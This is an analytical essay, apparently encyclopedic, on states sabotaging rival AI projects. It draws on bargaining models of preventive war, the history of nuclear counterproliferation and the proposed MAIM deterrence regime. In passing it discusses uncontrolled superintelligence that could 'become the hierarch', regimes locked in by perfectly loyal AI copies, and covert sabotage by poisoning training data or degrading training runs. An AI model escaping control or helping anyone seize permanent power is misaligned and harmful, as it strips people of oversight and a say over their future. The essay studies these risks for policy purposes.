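# Sabotaging a rival's AI project before it gains a decisive advantage: incentives, deterrence and the stakes of fixed values

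## What could a rival win with AI that others could not later undo?

In AI politics, sabotage means deliberately disrupting a rival's AI project, by anything from covert software tampering to missile strikes on data centres. Writers on AI and security discuss it mainly as a response to the possibility that whoever first builds a sufficiently capable system could gain power over everyone else and never have to give it up. Some expect rivals to act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose basing deterrence on the threat of such sabotage, a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Others think a preventive attack is unlikely, or doubt that AI could deliver that kind of power.

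Take two nuclear-armed states, a leader and a rival. The rival's intelligence service learns that AI systems now do most of the research at the leader's biggest AI company. One generation of systems took twelve months to build, the next took six, and the engineers expect the one after that to take three. If the time kept halving, all later generations would fit into the following three months. In practice the halving would stop at some limit, but the rival cannot tell where. Although the leader has threatened nobody, the rival's government still has to work out what it could lose and whether it could ever get it back.

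### A lead that grows

The rival's analysts have in mind an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, the research yields better systems, and those speed up the research again. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, according to the essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. If nothing stops the cycle, it leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs already outplay every human, and a superintelligence would be just as superior in physics, persuasion and war planning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of "frogs or fieldmice".

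The early stages of such a cycle were visible by December 2026. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at the American AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR, an independent evaluator with access to the company's internal data, attributed most of the gain to AI doing AI research, though Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

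Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would require AI to multiply researchers' labour about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Better algorithms supply only part of a model's progress and extra computing power supplies the rest, so algorithmic progress has to run perhaps two to three times as fast to double the whole. Algorithmic progress itself depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because easy discoveries also run out sooner. By the same reasoning, the help from AI must keep growing just to hold the faster pace. Cotra expects it to, and the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

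When the growth rate itself rises, a head start becomes a larger and larger relative lead, even if neither side outperforms the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a toy example of two economies on the same growth path, one of them a step ahead. With ordinary exponential growth, where output at time t is e^t, the leader is always about 2.7 times as large. If the growth rate rises so that output is e^(t²), the ratio becomes e^(2t+1), which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2.

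Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the far end of this process a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one actor to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep that position indefinitely. Many historical leads gave one actor that much power, or nearly that much, but did not last. In the late 1940s only the United States had usable atomic weapons, but both sides knew that the monopoly would be short because the Soviet programme was well under way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that AI could be different because the leader could reach a point after which it can permanently hold or even widen its lead. The leader would not need to conquer anyone, because, according to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an actor that can halt everyone else's technological development while continuing its own will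 eventually dominate.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a greater advantage, a full "strategic monopoly". A state could gain subnuclear dominance with a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure while leaving its nuclear missiles in working order. A strategic monopoly would leave rivals subject to one state's will, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book had already debated that conquest in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One saw a few hundred men with better technology defeating millions. Others replied that imported diseases and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spaniards, in which case better technology was only part of the explanation even in this standard example.

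Whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that a very advanced system might overwhelm a state that had only today's AI but fail against a state one step behind the leader. The lead would therefore have to be very large. Such a lead is less likely if reaching superintelligence takes months or years, as current methods suggest, than if it takes hours, because a slower process gives several projects time to advance at once. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that the leader would have to undermine the threat of nuclear retaliation, which some analysts doubt even a superintelligence could do. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but point out that a government that fears one may act anyway.

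### Following orders and acting on fixed values

Suppose the leader does get there first. The rival's position then depends heavily on who, if anyone, goes on giving the system orders.

Bostrom distinguished a "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for another, from a "sovereign", which acts on its own in the world in pursuit of possibly long-range aims. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace 2014), a summary of that chapter, identifies how much continuing say humans have in what the system does as one of the main differences. Taken literally, Bostrom's wording would cover an AI that did an office job. The sovereign that matters to a foreign government is one that acts on its own values at large scale, such as by running an economy or an army, without needing continued human instruction.

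Value loading means giving an AI the values it will act on. Developers already do this in a small way. A company that trains a chatbot to refuse requests for nerve gas recipes has loaded a value, and it can retrain the model next month if the chatbot refuses too much. If nobody can retrain a sovereign once its values are loaded, its developers have only one chance to get them right.

An instruction-following system serves the aims of whoever controls it, and control can change through an election, a coup or a death. Patell and Guest describe the general difficulty as a "type shift": a state's aims can change because different people come to make its decisions, or because the same people come to want different things. A friendly president may have a hostile successor, but a hostile government may also fall, soften or discover that it needs something from the rival, which can bargain, spy and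 catch up in the meantime. If the leading state instead builds a sovereign with fixed values, the rival has nothing to fear or hope for from that state's next election. Whether the sovereign's values give the rival's people a fair share of the future or a poor one, no later president can change it.

Grace reports Bostrom's view that genies and sovereigns differ only slightly and that each could more or less emulate the other. An owner might order an obedient system to build a sovereign.

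Obedient AI can also make a regime permanent. Lock-in means that people who object to the values or institutions they live under can no longer change them. Dictators have so far depended on soldiers and officials who might desert them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a regime that replaces these people with AI, stores a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model, and keeps renewing its workforce with copies of it. A human ruler would still give the orders, but opponents could no longer hope for the guards to desert. Lock-in could even happen by consent. Two countries might have machines enforce a treaty so reliably that it would still bind them after both regretted it.

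### Domination, exclusion and destruction

So the rival may have three quite different fears about the leader's project, and they do not call for the same response.

A state that is behind in AI may fear being dominated by a rival that controls a powerful system. In the extreme case, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", a state uses a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival. The fear depends on both the rival's intentions and its capabilities, so a believable change in either would reduce it. If the state that is behind expects to catch up in ten years, it needs assurance only for those ten years.

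A less violent possibility is that the losing side is permanently excluded from decisions about the future. Suppose the leader's developers give an AI sovereign the values of the governing party, or of the company's founders, and it then runs the world rather well. The people on the losing side are not bombed and may be richer than before, but they no longer have a part in deciding such things as who may claim resources beyond Earth or what rights digital minds should have. MacAskill and Moorhouse count both among the hard-to-reverse choices that an intelligence explosion would force on the world. The developers' good intentions would be little reassurance, because people who sincerely believe their values are right may be the keenest to make them permanent.

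The leader could cause destruction without intending it, because its company may lose control of its system. A superintelligence that nobody controls endangers every country, including the one that built it. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could turn the present anarchy among states into a hierarchy, but that an AI that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse, just over half gave a probability of at least 10 per cent to human extinction, or some similarly permanent and severe loss of power, through an inability to control future AI. The leader's own citizens share this danger, which gives the rival potential allies inside the leader's country.

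Hendrycks and colleagues combine domination and loss of control in a single argument. If the project succeeds it threatens its rivals' survival, and if it fails it threatens everyone's, so a rival has reason to stop it whichever outcome it expects. This is a persuasive account of motive, but it obscures how much the remedies differ. A credible promise not to attack would ease the fear of domination but do nothing about a loss of control. Better safety engineering would make destruction less likely but might well increase the fear of domination, because makers who can reliably control a system can also reliably use it against their rivals. Giving rivals a say in the sovereign's values before anyone fixes them would help against exclusion.

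### The parties and their means

A private company could attract an attack from a state without working for any government. In the United States, companies seem most eager and most able to build such systems, as Patell and Guest acknowledge, but they give several reasons why a foreign government might treat a company's project as a national one. The US government buys AI for military use, and in 2025 it made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It may draw closer to the companies later. Foreign observers may also assume a connection that does not exist. When DeepMind, Google's sister company, built a program that beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers read it as a sign of American state power.

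The winner could also be a faction within a state. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that power could end up with a single company or even one person. Insiders might hide instructions in the AI that runs an army, or a sitting leader might use such an army to override constitutional limits (a self-coup). The people with most to fear from the leading country's project could then be its own opposition party or a competing domestic firm.

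A rival that attacks the leader's data centres to keep the leader from becoming stronger later is making a preventive attack. The United States considered one against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A preemptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent, as when a government sees enemy crews fuelling their missiles and fires first. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters for AI because a training run is not an assault, so a strike on one would nearly always be preventive. A strike is harder to classify when the rival expects the leader to turn a finished system against it within days. Sabotage includes both kinds of attack when the target is an AI project, as well as much quieter work, such as an intrusion that degrades a training run while the engineers blame their own code.

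The rival could also make threats, hoping never to carry them out. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. A leader that expects intruders to spoil every large training run has less reason to begin one. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return, perhaps an embargo or a strike on something else the leader values, and may leave the training run untouched. The leader can use both methods too. It can bury its data centres so that an attack would achieve little, or promise to retaliate for any attack that gets through.

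## Why would a state attack a rival that has not attacked it?

A government that launches a preventive attack accepts certain losses now to avoid a danger that may never arrive. Its rival would presumably concede a lot to be left alone, so it is not obvious why the two do not make a deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treated this as the central puzzle about war in general. Both governments know beforehand that fighting will bring heavy losses, so they should be able to agree on roughly the outcome a war would produce without fighting one.

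In Fearon's illustration, two players divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player ($50 less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. On this view, saying that a state attacked because it expected to gain more than it lost, or because no world government was there to stop it, explains little. A bargain that both sides would have preferred to war still existed, and something must have kept them from reaching it.

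### What gets in the way of a bargain

One obstacle is private information. If both players in Fearon's example feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much. Talking may not correct the mistake, because each side has reasons to bluff and to hide its real strengths. Before the war of 1904–5, Japan could not persuade Russia that its forces were good just by saying so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

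AI would probably make such mistakes more common. Governments can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are hard to count and that existing measures of them are imprecise. Cyberattacks could also compromise one side's forces without its knowledge, so that both sides enter a confrontation expecting to win.

Fearon allowed that some prizes might be impossible to divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy, though he doubted that this explained many wars. Control of a superintelligence might look like such a prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that a bargain exists even when the prize can't be divided. The two sides could draw lots, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the destruction. The idea fails because nothing would oblige the loser of the draw to accept the result.

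Powell counted indivisible prizes as a kind of commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side, usually the one growing stronger, cannot bind itself to honour it later. Fearon had already explained preventive war in this way. A rising state has an incentive to promise moderation while it is weak, since it does not want to be attacked, but it will demand more once it is strong enough to get it. The declining state can foresee this even if nobody is lying and each government understands the other perfectly. In Fearon's account, it attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown, even if it does not expect an invasion.

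Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared that a stronger Russia would undermine their ally Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there in exchange for safety from attack. But Germany could not have relied on that promise, because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to use its advantage whatever its leaders had once intended. Fearon did not claim that this reasoning alone caused the war. In July 1914 German leaders still seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and fear of decline mainly made them more willing to risk a refusal.

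A rising state can sometimes avoid being attacked by giving away part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its neighbours make compensating gains, which reduced their reasons to attack it. A state leading in AI could in principle share its systems with rivals for the same reason.

### The decision in numbers

A simplified teaching version of Powell's model makes the choice easier to see. Let everything the two sides could share be worth 1, spread over a present period and a later one. The later period has weight δ (delta) and the present one has weight 1 − δ. By fighting now, the declining side expects a share p of the whole and pays a cost c. If it waits, the best it can hope for is that its rival concedes everything today, which is worth 1 − δ. Afterwards the rival is strong and leaves it only u. The declining side attacks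 if

p − c > (1 − δ) + δu

Suppose a state expects fighting to win it half of the total (p = 0.5) but cause it losses of 0.1, and the later period carries nine-tenths of the weight (δ = 0.9). If it expects nothing once the rival is strong (u = 0), it gets 0.4 from fighting and at most 0.1 from waiting, so it attacks. Changing just one of these numbers can reverse the decision.

| Case | Fighting now | Waiting, at best | Choice |
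|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, c = 0.1, δ = 0.9, u = 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Attack |
| The strong rival would leave it half (u = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.55 | Wait |
| Fighting is much costlier (c = 0.45) | 0.05 | 0.10 | Wait |
| The later period counts for less (δ = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.50 | Wait |

With the original values of p, c and δ, the threshold is u = 1/3. A declining side does better by waiting if it expects its rival to leave it more than a third of what is at stake.

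The attack in the top row is wasteful for both sides. If the rising side also loses 0.1 by fighting, each side gets 0.4 from a fight, so any lasting split between 40–60 and 60–40 would suit both. The rising side would agree to such a split but break the agreement in the later period. It can reliably hand over only what it holds today, and the present period carries only a tenth of the weight.

In Powell's own model the states divide a fresh supply of benefits in every period without end, and u is not a free number. It follows from the odds of a future war. Write r for the rising side's present chance of winning, D for the amount by which that chance is about to increase, and d for the fraction of all benefits that fighting would destroy. Once strong, the rising side must receive x* = (r + D)(1 − d), the amount it could get by fighting, and the declining side keeps the rest. After both sides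 of Powell's condition are multiplied by 1 − δ, the declining side attacks if

(1 − r)(1 − d) > (1 − δ) + δ(1 − x*)

This matches the teaching version, with 1 − x* in place of u. Take r = 0.5 and d = 0.2, which again make fighting worth 0.4. Even if the rival becomes certain to win (D = 0.5), the declining side would keep 0.2 in peacetime, because a settlement avoids the destruction and the strong side does not need to take that saving too. Waiting is then worth at most 0.28, which is less than 0.4, so the declining side still attacks. In Powell's model u can never fall below d, so it could come closer to zero only if the strong side could win with almost no damage, which is roughly what people fear from a decisive strategic advantage.

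For states that care enough about the future, Powell's condition is sure to hold when the declining side's gain from fighting now instead of later, D(1 − d), exceeds what the fighting destroys, d. In the example, the gain is 0.4 and the loss is 0.2. Powell found the same mechanism behind preemptive attacks and quarrels over strategic territory. In each, a large and rapid shift of power will soon take more from the declining side than the rising side can credibly promise to give back.

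### How well a lead in AI fits

A rival that sees the leader's development times halve is close to the top row of the table. The shift would be fast, so the period in which the leader could still make generous concessions is short compared with what follows, and δ is high. The shift might also be large. If it results in a strategic monopoly, u depends entirely on what the leader chooses to leave its rivals. The leader's present good intentions do little to raise u, because no court can enforce a promise between great powers.

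Rendall and colleagues mention that very capable AI might itself help states make binding commitments, for instance by monitoring arms agreements. But this help would come too late if only the system the rival fears could provide it.

Powell's model fits less well in other respects. War in the model permanently eliminates one side and lets the other keep what is left, whereas a raid on a data centre leaves the leader with its engineers and designs. If the leader can rebuild within a year, the attacker's expected share p may be small even if the raid goes perfectly. Strikes on nuclear programmes have often only delayed them. The leader may also have nuclear weapons, in which case c could exceed anything the attacker hopes to gain.

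Bargaining models of this kind also make a more basic assumption, that peace leaves more to share than war does. This is false if the leader's company could lose control of its system, so that finishing the project would probably destroy everyone. The leader should then want the project stopped as much as its rival does. A rival that attacked for this reason would be acting on a disagreement about the risk, which evidence might settle. That is closer to Fearon's problem of private information than to a broken promise.

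Fixed values in the leader's system would affect u in yet another way, because the rival could not hope to bargain for a larger share later.

### From the atomic monopoly to China's bomb

Scholars disagree about how much of the history of war this reasoning explains. Rendall and colleagues write that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared that a rival could gain a decisive advantage, citing Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000), which traces major wars to the fear of decline. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, said that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom Fearon also cites, held that preventive motives rarely cause a war on their own. A list of wars cannot settle the dispute because it omits the times a government felt the same fear and did not go to war, as happened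 several times in the early nuclear age.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was widely known as a pacifist. But according to a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he wrote in a letter in September 1945, about three weeks after the bombing of Nagasaki, that preventive war was the only way to save the world, though he would never advocate it. He came close to advocating it in a 1947 speech, when he suggested that the rest of the world should insist on international control of atomic energy to the point of going to war. He expected the Soviet government to give way, but thought that if it refused, a war in the next year or two might be short because only one side would have atomic bombs.

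Russell proposed an ultimatum, which he hoped would make war unnecessary. But when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war against Soviet Russia, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (The Spectator, 1996). In a letter that year, reprinted in The Spectator (1970), he acknowledged having once favoured "a policy of threats". His argument depended on a low cost of carrying out the threat, c, which would not last. He appears to have changed his mind only after the Soviet Union was known to have a hydrogen bomb, when that cost had risen beyond anything he was willing to contemplate.

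The American government could have issued such an ultimatum but never did, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Preventive war remained a temptation after the American monopoly ended. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower apparently believed that deterrence would work, but Powell treats the expense of keeping it up forever as a separate reason for preventive war. A state that expected to spend heavily every year just to avoid falling further behind in AI might come to think the same way.

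The best-documented case is the American debate over whether to stop China from building a nuclear bomb. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that his administration sent U-2 spy planes and satellites to find the Chinese facilities and started contingency plans for air attacks on them. Kennedy sought help from the Soviet leader Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, without success, and later approaches to the Soviets also failed. After talks with the government on Taiwan in 1963, American officials gave more thought to covert options, including a raid by Taiwanese commandos. The head of the US arms control agency remembered Kennedy thinking aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy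 the sites.

Until late 1963, the administration considered all this without a thorough study of how much harm a Chinese bomb would do. Robert Johnson of the State Department then wrote one, concluding that the bomb would neither pose a major threat to American interests nor change the balance of power in East Asia. He expected China to continue its border wars and its support for revolutionaries. Even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry" between the two countries, according to passages quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). A State Department study of October 1963, which the National Security Archive describes, found that the bomb's direct military value to China would be in deterring attacks on Chinese territory.

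In the model's terms, Kennedy had feared that u was low, and Johnson argued that it was high. The military facts were the same for both men, so the case for attacking rested on a judgement about life with a nuclear-armed China, which officials could revise. The title in *The Diplomat* perhaps gives the study too much credit for the outcome. Johnson's analysis also explained that acting without Moscow would be very damaging politically, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was still attracted to the use of force after the study. By the summer of 1964, President Lyndon Johnson had an election to fight and wanted no confrontation, and the Soviets were still unresponsive.

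American intelligence was also poor. Analysts had assumed that the Chinese would build their first bomb from plutonium, and were startled to find that the test of 16 October 1964 had used enriched uranium. The United States misunderstood the programme so badly that it could not have been confident of crippling it. After the test, senior officials no longer saw force as a realistic option unless China first committed a major act of aggression.

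### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Their statistical analysis found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had previously been in a violent conflict with the state building the programme, if that state was highly autocratic, or if the two had widely different foreign policy interests. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and fear of international condemnation also seemed to make no difference. Another team later re-ran the analysis with the original data and code and obtained the same estimate for the effect of violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the theory.

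The individual cases Fuhrmann describes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* suggest that retaliation and condemnation did matter to some governments. The United States held back from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it judged that the military toll would be too high. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, partly because India feared condemnation abroad. In 2007, President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", although he thought the mission itself would be easy.

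These findings may be compatible. A government that plans a strike and then cancels it out of fear has still seriously considered one, so data that count considered attacks and actual ones together don't show the effect of that fear. On this reading, hostility and distrust determine whether a state considers attacking, while what it expects to lose has more influence on whether it goes through with it. The data would then be a better guide to when states are tempted to attack than to when they do.

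Fuhrmann's survey finds that attackers targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times after 1941. Only a handful of these attacks took place outside an ongoing war, and all the targeted states were undemocratic. The clearest peacetime examples are Israel's raids on Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and on the Syrian reactor in 2007. Israel left Algeria's nuclear programme alone. Algeria may also have wanted a bomb and was unfriendly to Israel, but the two had never fought a major war. Israel has since attacked Iran's nuclear programme too. According to a commentary published by Georgia Tech, assassins killed ten scientists involved in that programme between 2007 and the Israeli operation.

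A state that starts a nuclear weapons programme signals that its bargaining position will improve. Because this takes years, other states have both the opportunity and a reason to settle old grievances by force before the programme is complete. Sobek, Foster and Robison found this pattern, which the bargaining models predict, in cross-national data on armed conflicts.

Still, most shifts of this kind have passed without an attack. None of the strikes in Fuhrmann's survey hit a state that went on to acquire nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all completed their first bombs without a rival bombing their facilities, though several had bitter enemies that considered it. This is partly a selection effect, since a successful strike keeps its target off the list. But seven exceptions are a lot for a theory in which a looming shift of power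 is enough to cause an attack. The inequality allows for them, because a high c or a u above the tipping point produces peace. However, the model can't predict much without values for its variables, and in a real crisis worried officials have to guess those values.

*Unfair Fights*, a study of emerging nuclear capability and preventive conflict, concludes that preventive conflict is likelier the more unequal the two sides are to begin with, and that a rising state's approach to parity is not particularly dangerous. This contradicts *power transition* theories, which hold that war is especially likely when a rising state draws level with the dominant one. The case of Israel and Iraq fits the study's conclusion, since a strong state that attacks a much weaker one can expect to win (high p) and lose little (low c). The comparison with AI is harder because the United States and China are far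 more evenly matched, which by this finding should make an attack less likely. The state with the most reason to attack would also be behind in AI, whereas Israel was defending a lead in nuclear technology.

### Bostrom's application to superintelligence

Bostrom extended this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence*. Rendall and colleagues cite the book alongside Copeland's on the history of preventive war. They think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war to stop a rival's project if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Such evidence would change two of the numbers, bringing the shift of power close and making a very low u believable.

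Without such evidence, the same paper predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of a preventive attack for as long as they do. A government might then start to think seriously about its position only once an intelligence explosion was under way. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations had nearly four years between the first detailed intelligence estimate of China's nuclear programme, in December 1960, and the test in October 1964, and the analysis that did most to calm the debate arrived about three years in. A state whose rival was already in an intelligence explosion might have only months to plan an attack that would work, and perhaps even less time to find out that it was unnecessary.

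## How would deterrence by threats of sabotage work?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published in March 2025, offers governments a plan to adopt before they face such a hurried decision. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. They want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI, and use MAIM to deter one another from trying to dominate. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr calls MAIM the "linchpin" of the plan and disagrees with it.

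### From a bid for dominance to a stalemate

The argument begins with a state that lets AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from ordinary practice, in which AI assists human researchers. If only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could invent and field weapons faster than anyone could respond, and they think this speed would matter more than any particular weapon.

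Rivals have a motive to stop a state's AI project whether or not the state keeps control of the system it builds. A loss of control would alarm even the state's allies. If the state keeps control, its rivals have no reason to trust assurances that it will use the system peacefully. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a commentary from the think tank IAPS, says China would fear that the Communist Party would lose power altogether or that the country would stop being a great power.

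Rivals are also able to carry out sabotage, at least for now. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that builders can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company that tried to fix these weaknesses would meanwhile fall behind its competitors.

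The leader expects rivals to disable its project before it succeeds, so it never bids for a decisive advantage. The resulting stalemate postpones superintelligence without requiring a treaty.

Critics have questioned the first and last steps in this chain. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney identify the first premise as the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. They doubt that one state could get that far ahead when China and the United States are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

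The last step depends on what the leader believes. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that states need only recognise their situation, but *Against racing to AGI* treats this as a demanding condition: the main decision-makers "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". A president who thinks superintelligence is marketing hype will not expect anyone to attack a data centre over it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services need little reason to spy on rival AI projects, and that cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. That is a good reason to expect foreign agencies to be ready, but a threat deters a government only if it knows about the threat, and cyber units keep their preparations secret.

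### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, in which intelligence services find out what a rival is building and where. Espionage damages nothing, but every later attack depends on it. The next rung is covert sabotage. A blackmailed employee might alter the training data, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Training runs often go wrong without sabotage, so the engineers may suspect nothing. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

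Overt cyberattacks come next, for example on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station. Physical strikes on data centres would be a further escalation, though Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would probably not need them. The highest level is wider hostilities, in which states threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI.

A state escalates mainly because milder measures have failed. It turns to open cyberattacks if covert methods prove too limiting, considers missiles if the cyberattacks fall short, and risks a wider conflict only in dire circumstances. These thresholds depend on how well the attacker's own efforts are going, so the leader cannot tell from the escalation ladder which stage of AI development would provoke which response. They also mean, as *Against racing to AGI* points out, that if a project became very resistant to hackers and spies, only missiles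 would be left to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line for the target. They think disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation with full autonomy. They don't think the line has to be precise. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone, however. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague to influence anyone.

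Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are stricter about what counts as a red line. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They think a red line must mark an activity that rivals can monitor, that relates to the danger, and that both sides know is forbidden. One of their examples is training a model that reaches a stated level of hacking ability. The recursion clearly relates to the danger but is hard to monitor. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's research, and a foreign government would not have that data.

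Hendrycks and Khoja also want the early rungs of the escalation ladder to serve as warnings. Small interventions would show a rival that others were growing uneasy and were prepared to go further. If all other communication failed, the rival would learn from the attack itself that it had crossed a line. This purpose is hard to reconcile with secrecy. If engineers blame a failed training run on their own code, they lose time but their government gets no warning. An attack that the victim can trace does serve as a warning, but it also lets the victim know whom to retaliate against.

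### The nuclear comparison

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, say MAD was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. Each country could expect that if it attacked first, the other's second strike would destroy it.

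| | Nuclear MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| What the other side threatens | The attacker's whole society | The AI project and, on the top rung, other assets |
| When the blow falls | After the attack | Before the bid succeeds |
| Type of deterrence | Punishment | Mostly denial |
| What has to survive | Enough weapons to strike back | The ability to see and disable the project |

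Hendrycks and Khoja reject several objections that treat MAIM as a threat of retaliation, because it works by preemption. Wildeford and Delaney had argued that MAIM lacked MAD's reliable retaliation and that victims might not know who had attacked them. But disabling a project stops it even if no one can identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't need to last as long as MAD has. It has to hold only for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime that they can verify.

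Adding punishment to denial can deter a leader even when sabotage is less likely to succeed. Suppose a successful bid is worth 100 to the leader, an attempt uses resources worth 10, and rivals disable the project with probability s. Bidding is then worth 100(1 − s) − 10 on average. If a leader that holds back gets nothing, it will bid unless s is above 0.9. If rivals also impose a punishment that leaves the leader worse off by a further 40 whenever they stop the project, the leader gives up once s passes about 0.64.

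Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, object to MAIM partly because pure denial, which threatens only the programme itself, gives a government little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that halting has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". The government loses the programme either way, so it might as well continue and risk an attack.

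Hendrycks and Khoja respond by narrowing the threat. If rivals threaten only especially risky methods such as a recursion, a leader that complies can keep the rest of its AI programme. If that is worth 30, the leader holds back once s passes 0.6, even without any punishment. They add that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, leaving less for research, so the threat could slow a project even if it failed to stop it.

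This is a reasonable answer for moderate prizes. But if a decisive strategic advantage is worth 1,000 to the leader and the other numbers stay the same, sabotage has to succeed more than 96 per cent of the time to deter it. The larger the prize a government thinks it could win, the more reliable the sabotage must be, unless rivals also threaten something beyond the project.

### What states would have to maintain

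To keep MAD stable, the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, which limited the defences that might have let one side attack without fearing retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to keep MAIM stable. They argue that each state should make its escalation ladder known in advance, so that a rival that discovers a cyberattack does not mistake it for the start of a general war. States should build large data centres in remote places, much as they kept missile silos away from big cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should also develop more ways to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that they have alternatives to missiles.

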